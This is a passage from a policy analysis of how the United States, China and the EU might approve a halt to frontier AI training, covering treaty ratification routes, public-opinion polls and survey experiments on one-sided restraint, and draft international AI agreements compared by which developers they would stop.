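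Under a common trigger rule, American competitors could replace the halted company only briefly. In the worked example, Anthropic has to stop 1.7 months after OpenAI, and the armed forces would then depend on models below the trigger. The security agencies might ask to exempt military training runs. An exemption could win over the agencies and some senators, but it would also let the most dangerous work continue in secret and give Beijing a reason to demand the same.

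Supporters would also need someone whose approval would reassure doubtful senators. The Joint Chiefs could do this on nuclear testing, but nobody has comparable authority on AI. The closest may be the director of the National Security Agency, who already decides which models cross the cyber threshold in Trump's June executive order.

Money can also help win ratification votes. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects in return for supporting the Panama Canal treaty. Putnam argues that such concessions should go to people who might change their votes, even if the money would do more for the country elsewhere. Compensating the halted company for all its losses might therefore achieve little if its home-state senators already supported the treaty. A smaller sum for cyber defense in an undecided senator's state could do more.

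### American routes around a treaty

The State Department recommended that Nixon send the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement of the same year to both chambers for a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. An AI agreement that won 62 Senate votes would fall short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty but could pass as a joint resolution if the House also approved it.

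A president can also make an executive agreement without asking Congress. That would be enough to set up an incident channel, but it would be a weak basis for stopping a private company, because a president cannot gain new powers over American businesses by making a promise to a foreign government. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A halted AI company could make a similar argument unless an existing law clearly allowed the order. The next president could also abandon the agreement.

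Congress could instead pass an ordinary law, with or without an international agreement. The law might set a trigger for halting training by American developers and take effect only once the president certified that China had adopted the same rule. If the president vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Passing a halt over Trump's veto would therefore be even harder than ratifying a treaty he supported.

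Another American law, from 1961, forbids the government to commit the country to reducing or limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with authority from Congress. The law helps explain why Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to Congress.

It is unclear whether this law covers private AI training. The government does not own OpenAI's unfinished models, and most of the company's customers are civilians, so a court might not consider a training run an American armament. But a model that could break into well-defended systems would have obvious military value, and an order to stop building its successor would limit what the armed forces could later use. The case for coverage would be stronger if the company was training the model under a defense contract. A president could try to avoid the question by making a political promise with no legal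 force, as Eisenhower did with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, but would probably still need a law from Congress to bind the company.

Even a ratified treaty may need a separate law to apply it to American companies. In April 1997, supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected that law to reach the Senate floor within a month, but Congress did not pass it until October 1998. A similar 18-month delay for an AI treaty would be more than twice as long as the American lead in the worked example. To avoid this, Congress would have to pass the enforcement law together with the treaty, which would give the House a say as well.

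### Approval in China and the European Union

In China, the cabinet negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify important ones. President Xi Jinping then completes the ratification, but his power comes mainly from leading the Communist Party. The party's leaders settle their position before the Standing Committee votes, and the committee is not known to have rejected a treaty they supported.

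The legislature's schedule can still be useful to Chinese leaders. The legislature's Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but the government completed ratification only on 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate voted. The government may simply have been meeting the deadline of 29 April, when the convention took effect. It sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the legislature a few years after signing it, but the legislature has still not approved it. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders are waiting for the United States to ratify first.

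China's real win-set depends on what the party leadership, the armed forces, the security ministries and the officials responsible for industry would accept. These groups argue in private, so American negotiators would find it hard to tell which terms they might oppose. Putnam expects diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship to have a larger win-set but a weaker excuse for refusing concessions. Xi could hardly claim that the National People's Congress would not let him halt training at a Chinese company. He could impose or reverse such a halt faster than an American president could.

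In the European Union, national ministers meeting in the Council approve international agreements, and the European Parliament must consent to many of them. For most subjects, the Council needs the support of 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which resisted legal duties for developers of general-purpose models in 2023, have nearly half the population but would need a fourth country to block an agreement. If the agreement also touched on national security, which EU law leaves to member countries, each country might have to ratify it separately, and France could then refuse a training halt for Mistral without support from other countries.

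### The votes applied to an AI halt

The votes most clearly suggest that senators would oppose a permanent rule that stops American developers but not Chinese ones. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, the Senate opposed a similar division of duties. Even in 1972, when senators accepted a temporary disadvantage, most wanted equal limits in the next agreement.

Past ratification votes are weak evidence of how senators would treat a halt of a few months that applied to an American company first because it was the first to reach a trigger common to every country. No Senate has voted on anything like it. Senators accepted temporary inequality in 1972, but the United States gave up only launchers it did not plan to build. They accepted treaties that left some rivals unbound in 1963 and 1997, but the United States gave up tests it could move underground and chemical weapons it was already destroying.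 The leading company's next AI model would be much more valuable than any of these.

Senators would also have to vote before they knew which company would have to stop. The Senate took seven weeks after signature to approve the Limited Test Ban Treaty and more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either would be too slow if negotiations began only after a model had crossed the trigger. Not knowing which company would have to stop could make the vote easier, since no single company would have as much reason to lobby against the treaty, but most senators would expect the company to be American.

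Equal obligations would not guarantee a majority, let alone 67 Senate votes. In 1997, 29 of the 55 Republican senators voted for a chemical weapons ban that several hostile states had not joined. In 1999, when Republicans again held 55 seats, only four of them voted for a nuclear test ban that could not take effect without China and Russia. An AI halt that bound China equally could still fail if senators doubted that inspectors would catch cheating or that the armed forces could manage without the next model.

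## Opinion surveys and experiments on one-sided restraint

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but they could support an international agreement to slow it and still object to halting OpenAI while Chinese companies kept training. Pollsters have often asked about slowing AI, less often about agreements with other countries, and rarely about restraint that doesn't apply to rivals.

### Slowing AI, with no rival mentioned

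In a poll by The Associated Press and the research center NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave competing with China the same importance.

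Support for a pause can look just as strong. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 US adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor and 16% opposed. But the question mentioned no drawbacks and no other countries, so respondents could imagine every country pausing together.

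Support for a halt also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The second result is the better guide because a government considering a halt would usually have milder measures available. It may still understate support for a halt after a model has crossed a capability trigger. The standards in the question were supposed to prevent AI from escaping human control, and voters might answer differently if they learned that a company's safeguards were not yet good enough to do that.

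The AI Policy Institute also found that 55% favored coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Allies are the easiest partners to accept, so this result is weak evidence of how respondents would view an agreement with China.

### Accepting the risk of falling behind

Several American pollsters have asked people to weigh AI safety against speed or national leadership. Gallup did so without naming China, though its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on technological competition with China (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News presented speed as a way to stay ahead of "countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a survey for Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research asked voters which of two policies was riskier. Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter rules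 and the American lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

| Pollster | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Fox News (Balara) | Published December 2025; registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
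| RMG Research (Napolitan News Service) | 9–10 March 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict regulation, 23% unsure |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |

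None of these questions mentions a halt. A voter who would accept stricter rules even if they meant losing the lead might be thinking of safety tests, and might oppose an order to stop training. On the other hand, the Change Research question is about risking the whole lead, while in the worked example halting OpenAI alone would shorten the lead by less than two months.

Despite the Change Research majority, voters still care about competition with China. In the same firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities supported stricter rules at home and also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similarly mixed views in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

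A halt on one company might suit people who want AI development to slow down but also want the United States to keep its lead. Pollsters could test this by describing the halt to everyone and telling only a randomly chosen half of the sample that the United States would remain ahead. Any difference in opposition between the two groups would show how much of it came from fear of losing the lead.

The best evidence from outside the United States is a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei published his call for pacing. Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30–40% in each country preferred to continue, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

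Public First also asked about falling behind other countries. In both Britain and Canada, 53% would accept this to put safety first, as Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*. But neither country leads in AI, so these respondents were mostly giving up a lead their country did not have. The answers of Trump's 2024 voters are more relevant to an American halt. Nearly half thought the United States should not let other countries overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The same voters favored a pause by 44% to 40% when the choice was only between reducing risks and gaining further benefits.

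### How naming China changes the answer

In the American polls above, the share choosing speed or worrying more about strict rules rises from 9% when the question doesn't mention China to 20% and 33% when it does. The polls also offered different choices to different groups of people, so the increase may not be due only to the mention of China.

By July 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, had made a cleaner comparison by asking the same people twice. At first, 19% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did, though half still preferred limits on American development. The 14-point change is probably larger than a real debate would produce, because respondents heard one side's argument immediately before answering again. In a campaign over a halt, supporters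 would also be warning voters about the dangerous model.

Many people's view of the race also differs from the capability indexes. In June 2026 Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% thought the two were about equal. The remaining third were mostly unsure. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also reports that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

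A question about giving up the American lead therefore makes little sense to many respondents. Someone who believes China is already ahead might reject any halt as too risky, or might think there was no lead left to protect. If a president explained that the United States was seven months ahead and would stay ahead, some of these people could change their minds, but existing polls don't show how many.

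### Experiments with varied terms

Researchers can better measure the effect of a rival's behavior by varying it at random. In a conjoint experiment, a common design, they show each respondent two proposed agreements, with each term chosen at random, and ask which is better. If respondents pick proposals with strong inspections more often than those without them, the inspections must be the reason, because the other terms average out.

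Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used this design for climate agreements in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), with respondents in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support rose with the number of participating countries and fell as the cost to households increased. Respondents also preferred agreements with a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. For AI, which countries took part would matter more than how many, since an agreement between only the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training.

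People who prefer wide participation may still be willing to act without it. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), which used surveys in the United States and 25 other countries, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little enthusiasm for limiting fossil fuels if and only if other countries did the same. People were much readier to punish polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluters were violating a treaty. If opinion on AI worked the same way, many Americans would judge a halt on its merits, whatever China did, and would expect Washington to pressure Beijing through trade or chip sales.

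In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments to test American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Earlier polls had found widespread opposition, but they had asked about the weapons in isolation. Verasight later asked about a pause on AI in the same way.

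The contrast makes sense because one country's emission cuts do some good even if others keep polluting, and polluting doesn't give those others a way to attack it. A country that gives up a weapon, however, may be vulnerable to one that keeps it. Support for a one-sided AI halt could therefore depend heavily on whether voters see a frontier model as a shared hazard, like pollution, or as a weapon. A halt triggered by cyber risks would probably push opinion toward Horowitz's result, while one triggered by AI escaping human control might bring it closer to Tingley and Tomz's.

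*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses. One possible reason is that they did not want to leave such a dangerous technology to an enemy. If so, a warning about a model's power could raise both V, the harm from losing the lead, and D, the damage from a catastrophe, in the acceptance condition.

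Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) reported the most relevant recent experiment on AI rules in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed pairs of proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal favored either innovation or safety, gave control to either governments or companies, and set rules either nationally or internationally. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, not the training of frontier models.

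Across the seven countries, putting safety first raised the chance that respondents would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. International rules raised it by about a quarter as much. Interest in international rules was lowest in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a halt. Americans showed no clear preference, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

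Respondents rated even the less popular options favorably on average, so these results do not show that they reject international limits. The results also do not directly measure support for one-sided restraint, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary what other countries would do. A follow-up could vary whether only the leading company or every company stops, and whether China has agreed to the same trigger.

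### Chinese answers

Chinese respondents may have reasons to give the answer they think the government wants. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019) with list experiments, in which one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive one. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who did. Robinson and Tannenberg found that support for the Chinese government was about 25 percentage points lower by this method than when they asked directly.

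The bias in Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese results is probably smaller than 25 points, because AI regulation is a less sensitive topic than loyalty to the government, and choosing between two complicated proposals reveals less about a person than answering a direct question. But a preference for national rules is also the safe answer in China, and the experiment cannot distinguish sincere preference from caution. Candid answers would be even harder to get on whether Beijing should halt a Chinese company while American ones continued, and it is unclear whether anyone has asked. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries.

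### Officials, legislators and specialists

Officials and senators could block a halt even if the public supported it, but researchers know much less about their opinions than about the public's. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025). A majority supported federal oversight of AI, though many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI themselves. City and county officials have no say over a treaty, and their views are a poor guide to those of the National Security Council or the Senate.

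Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with a university-level education, a high income and a managerial or professional job favored safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did, and government control more strongly. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules. If national officials resemble the first group, they may be less willing than the public to delay a new model, though more comfortable ordering a company to do it. The resemblance may be slight, however, because officials also receive intelligence briefings and answer for national defense.

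It is uncertain whether any survey has asked national officials, legislators or security specialists about a halt that leaves rivals free to keep training. Even a good survey of them could understate their willingness, a problem that public polls do not have. An official who expected to negotiate with Beijing would have a reason to sound unwilling, as Bessent did before the September talks.

### From opinion to a treaty vote

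People who choose a pause in a survey give up nothing by doing so, whereas a real pause could eliminate jobs at the halted company and let a Chinese competitor release a better model first. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposes new regulation, dismissed the Politico poll as a typical technology panic. He pointed out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fears to fade with experience. They may, but using a chatbot at work teaches people little about whether a later model could break into a power grid.

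These opinions may also be too weakly held to influence legislators. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about human extinction have increased public interest in regulating AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) argues that politicizing the subject makes people less likely to mobilize over it. Senators can safely ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue, particularly if a smaller group, such as a large company's employees and investors, cares strongly about it.

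In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty a few months after a poll found that about four in five Americans supported it. An AI treaty would need Republican votes to reach a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so the opinions of Republican voters matter more than the national average. Those opinions are divided but not hostile. In the RMG Research survey, 48% of Republicans considered light regulation the bigger risk, slightly more than the 42% of Democrats who did. In the Change Research survey, more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. Both surveys took place before Trump had taken a position on a particular halt, and many of his voters might change their answers once he did.

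## Draft AI agreements compared by whom they would halt

Researchers have drafted several AI treaties, though voters and senators have not yet had one to judge. The researchers had to decide what the US and Chinese governments would need before halting training. Hardly any of them expected either government to halt one company for long while its rivals kept training.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) comes closest to a halt that starts with one company. Under its scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous ability and add safety measures. Developers resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

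OpenAI went through most of these steps with Astra, but no competitor had agreed to pause because an OpenAI model had failed a test.

Coordinated pausing is stricter than a common trigger rule, which would let Anthropic keep training until its own model crossed the trigger. If OpenAI built a dangerous model, Anthropic and Moonshot would both have to stop related work at once, although neither had built one. Nobody could then overtake OpenAI by repeating the work that had made its model dangerous. But a Chinese company months behind would lose time because of an American model, and someone would have to decide which work was related, when almost any improvement in a model's programming ability could also help it break into computer systems.

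Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. A law could also require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust obstacle in the United States, but the Chinese government would have to impose the same duty on Chinese companies.

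### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, proposes stopping frontier training everywhere at once. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

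The two countries would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council could adopt a new policy only if all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor training and test models, but any council member could veto the body's decisions.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Models already in use in 2025 exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, before it could begin. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ calculations to train them further.

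If monitoring of an approved run revealed worrying abilities or behavior, the technical body could order a pause in that run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. A pause in a single run might affect only one company, as a developer-only halt does, but the general ban would already prevent its competitors from using the pause to build a frontier model. A pause in a class of runs, such as all those using a particular method, would be more like coordinated pausing.

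The veto limits this power. On a plain reading, Washington could cancel a pause at an American company, and Beijing could cancel one at a Chinese company. But either country's inspector could keep a run from starting by withholding approval, so each government could more easily prevent its rival's companies from starting a run than make them stop one.

A second version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of this version, an international agency approves training runs, and a developer can go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. The agency keeps information about a run to itself unless it finds a violation. This would protect companies' secrets better, but both governments would have to trust the agency's judgement.

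MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, but they chose a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute limits because capability tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They would use tests to adjust the limit, lowering it when a new model matched an older one's abilities using less compute.

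Such adjustments would matter because, by an estimate MIRI cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the permitted maximum would achieve as much as one nine times larger does today. The draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, stopping work that a narrower halt might allow.

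A common trigger rule would depend on tests that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties: ensuring that inspectors test the right model, protecting both countries' secrets, and designing tests that work. Secure areas on chips could restrict the machines to software that both countries had approved, but existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. A compute limit avoids disputes over test results but also stops companies whose models might be harmless.

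MIRI acknowledges that the halt in its agreement might last decades, deprive the public of useful new AI abilities and end the United States' technological lead. A halt of a few months could preserve that lead, but an advantage in today's models might mean little after 20 years. MIRI also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

MIRI's *Summary* sets out a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and invite other countries to join only after taking these steps. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 is an early step on this route.

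### Proposals that begin in the United States

Some researchers and campaigners would let the United States act before it had an agreement with China. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wanted an immediate US pause, but did not expect any country to risk its advantage for long unless others paused too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that American rules might be enough for a while if strict controls on chip exports and very strong security kept China well behind.

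The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, developed the plan in *How to pace the US frontier* in 2026. The plan would initially apply to all American frontier developers, so its simplest option is a national halt to training. The government would require these companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A later rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies had to publish, and let them use the remaining 5% to improve their models.

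Under the group's proposal for risk-based limits, the United States could match similar Chinese regulation or loosen its own rules if China accelerated. More generally, the group expects the United States to speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and methods.

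The group also considered how a government might abuse these powers. Officials could not easily use compute shares to punish one company, because the same shares would apply to every frontier developer. Rules that depend on experts' judgement of risk would be easier to misuse. A developer-only halt could be misused too if officials could influence the tests. A company already in dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, would have reason to suspect such influence.

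Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, would still prefer an agreement with China, which it thinks could buy years or even decades. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while others checked that it was doing so, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose the computing capacity they had built under it. The United States might put new data centers in Mongolia and China might put some in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. This would make a sudden race less likely, but few governments would willingly put their most valuable computers where a rival could destroy them.

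### Starting together

Bessent rejected a pause because China would not pause. A treaty or an American law could address his objection by making the halt depend on what China did.

The most direct way is to have both countries stop on the same day, so that neither has to trust the other to follow. But developers would have reason to rush large runs before the date, and a company halfway through a run would lose more than one that had just finished. MIRI's draft also gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to find and declare their large groups of chips, so for up to four months neither government could be sure that the other had stopped.

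The treaty could also enter into force once the United States and China had both ratified it, regardless of which other countries had joined. MIRI's draft needs both countries but has no article on entry into force. Under this condition, the first of the two to ratify would not have to halt until the other had ratified too. But either government could delay the treaty to win better terms while training continued in both countries.

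The economist Scott Barrett's study of environmental treaties, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), analyzes minimum participation clauses, which keep an agreement from taking effect until enough countries have joined. Barrett emphasizes that because no world government can force states to cooperate, an agreement must give them their own reasons to join and comply. A minimum participation clause helps only if the countries that have joined would refuse to go ahead without the others.

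Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt sets back the country that adopts it by 3 and gives every country, including itself, a safety benefit worth 2. A country that halts alone loses 1, while its rival gains 2 without halting. If both halt, each gains 1. Under a clause that requires both to halt, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of 2, so it has a reason to accept.

The same clause works less well if it also requires a third country to take part. If all three halt, each gains 3. If only the other two halt, the third country gains 4 and they gain 1 each. Because the two still gain, the third country can expect them to drop the requirement and halt without it. This is another reason to require only the United States and China to take part. It assumes that the two would still benefit from halting without the third country, which they might not if that country were close to overtaking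 them.

A treaty could take effect once its members account for a minimum share of an activity, instead of naming the countries that must join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. An AI treaty could require members with 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, which today would take both the United States and China. Naming the two countries would be simpler, because governments could disagree over the shares, particularly if some of them hid chips, and the balance might change before the treaty took effect.

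### Stopping first, with conditions

The United States could also halt an American company immediately and give China a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to join. The law would have to define joining. If it required Chinese developers to halt at once, China would be agreeing to stay behind. It could instead require China only to adopt the same trigger, pass a law to enforce it and admit inspectors, so that Chinese developers could continue until they reached the trigger. China would find the second definition easier to accept, and it would better fit the Chinese demand for equal rules.

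A deadline has little force if the government that set it keeps extending it, as Gorbachev did with his nuclear test moratorium. An automatic lapse would avoid this by ending the halt on day 91 unless the president certified that China had joined, so nobody in Washington would have to take responsibility for resuming training.

An automatic lapse could let a company resume training while its model was still dangerous. Congress could require the company to meet safety conditions first, but Beijing might then expect the halt to continue whether it joined or not. Beijing could also deliberately miss the deadline and benefit from the months in which the American company had been halted. That benefit would be small if another American developer was close behind the halted one.

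Another safeguard is to limit the halt's length according to the country's lead. A national halt might end after half the time China would need to catch up, which would be three months by MIRI's estimate and six by the AI Futures Project's. The US government and the halted companies could each choose the estimate that suited them. Publishing the end date would also show China how long it had to wait if it did not want to join.

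A limit based on the gap with China makes less sense for a halt that binds only one company, because once that company's nearest American competitor has caught up, the country loses little more from the halt.

### Leaving the agreement

The right to withdraw protects a government whose rival never joins, breaks the rules or moves ahead. MIRI and Finke would both let a country leave if extraordinary events threatened its vital interests, but they differ greatly on what should happen after it leaves.

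Finke proposes a five-year agreement under which a new organization would determine when development could safely continue. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A member could leave earlier with four months' notice. Only about 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were that short. Finke would omit the right to leave early if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

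MIRI's draft agreement requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or disable them under supervision. If the country then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use military force. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so few senators would see withdrawal as a usable option when it meant giving up much of what made the country a leader in AI.

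A long notice period for withdrawal is less dangerous when all developers have stopped training. Under a common trigger rule, a 12-month notice period could outlast the American lead, because Chinese developers would keep training until they reached the trigger. Finke also warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, so a treaty that is very hard to leave may not be more reliable.

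*AI breakout time* proposes another kind of protection, based on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That agreement limited equipment and material so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough fuel for a bomb. A similar limit on AI chips could give countries time to respond if one of them resumed training. But companies need large numbers of chips to serve their customers, so a limit low enough to slow a violator might also restrict ordinary use.

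### One case under five rules

Suppose OpenAI's newest model crosses a cyber trigger, Anthropic is close behind, and a Chinese developer is several months further back. The table applies five rules to this case. No government has taken a public position on any of these rules, so the entries are inferences from official statements, votes and past treaties.

| Rule | Who stops first | Objection it answers or provokes | Consent needed | Likely effect on Washington's win-set | Likely effect on Beijing's win-set |
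|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only halt | OpenAI; nobody follows | Protects most of the national lead, but singles out one company and leaves China free | US president and probably Congress; the Senate if a treaty requires the halt | Wider than for a national halt, but narrowed by the lack of Chinese duties | Wide for a halt on OpenAI, very narrow for one on a Chinese company |
| National halt | All American frontier developers | Treats American companies alike, but lets China catch up | US president and probably Congress | Narrowest of the five | China has nothing to approve and would probably welcome the halt |
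| Common trigger rule | OpenAI, then Anthropic, then the Chinese developer | Gives everyone the same rule, but could cost the United States its lead and invites fears of cheating | Both governments, and Congress or the Senate | Widened by Chinese duties, narrowed by the loss of the lead | Probably the widest for a rule that binds China |
| Developer-only halt with a deadline | OpenAI; China adopts the trigger in time or the halt lapses | Answers the fear that China will never follow, but may look like an ultimatum | The United States to begin, both countries to continue | Wider than for an unconditional halt at first, then the same as for a common trigger rule | Wider if joining means adopting the trigger, narrower if it means stopping at once |
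| Worldwide halt | All frontier developers together | Nobody goes first, but China stays behind and everyone gives up new models | Both governments and other countries with frontier developers | Widened by keeping the lead, narrowed by cost and doubts about inspections | Narrow unless China gets something in return, such as chips |

These entries would change if a Chinese company reached the trigger first. Beijing would then have to decide whether to halt its leading developer while American companies continued, and would probably raise the objections that Americans raise now. Washington would welcome the Chinese halt but might hesitate to join if its own companies had almost caught up.

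Getting consent within each government is more complicated than the table suggests, because several agencies share responsibility for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some role in governing frontier AI. None of them clearly controls model testing, release decisions or talks with foreign governments about AI risks. China also divides responsibility among regulators, ministries and the armed forces. For a developer-only halt, the American agencies would have to agree on one model's test results. Under a common trigger rule, the Chinese agencies would also have to accept those results, and the American agencies would have to accept results from China.

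### Narrow and wide halts

A halt that binds only a government's own leading developers requires the fewest approvals and the smallest concessions. But OpenAI would ask why it alone had to stop, and senators would ask why China had no duties.

A national halt addresses OpenAI's complaint but puts the whole American lead at risk. A common trigger rule also addresses the senators' complaint, but it requires China's consent and tests that both countries trust. A worldwide halt removes the problem of who goes first, but every participating country gives up new models, and any other country able to build them has to join or face pressure to stop.

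Unequal terms would not avoid this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants "some constraints" on Chinese AI development but only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Senators might prefer these terms to a common trigger rule, but they would conflict with Beijing's demand that American companies face equal rules. MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire's approach treats the talks as an arms control negotiation.

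A halt with a deadline is meant to take effect with few approvals and gain more later. But if China joined, the temporary halt on OpenAI would become a common trigger rule, under which Anthropic would soon have to stop as well. Senators who had accepted the temporary halt might reject the common rule, and if China expected that, it would have little reason to join.
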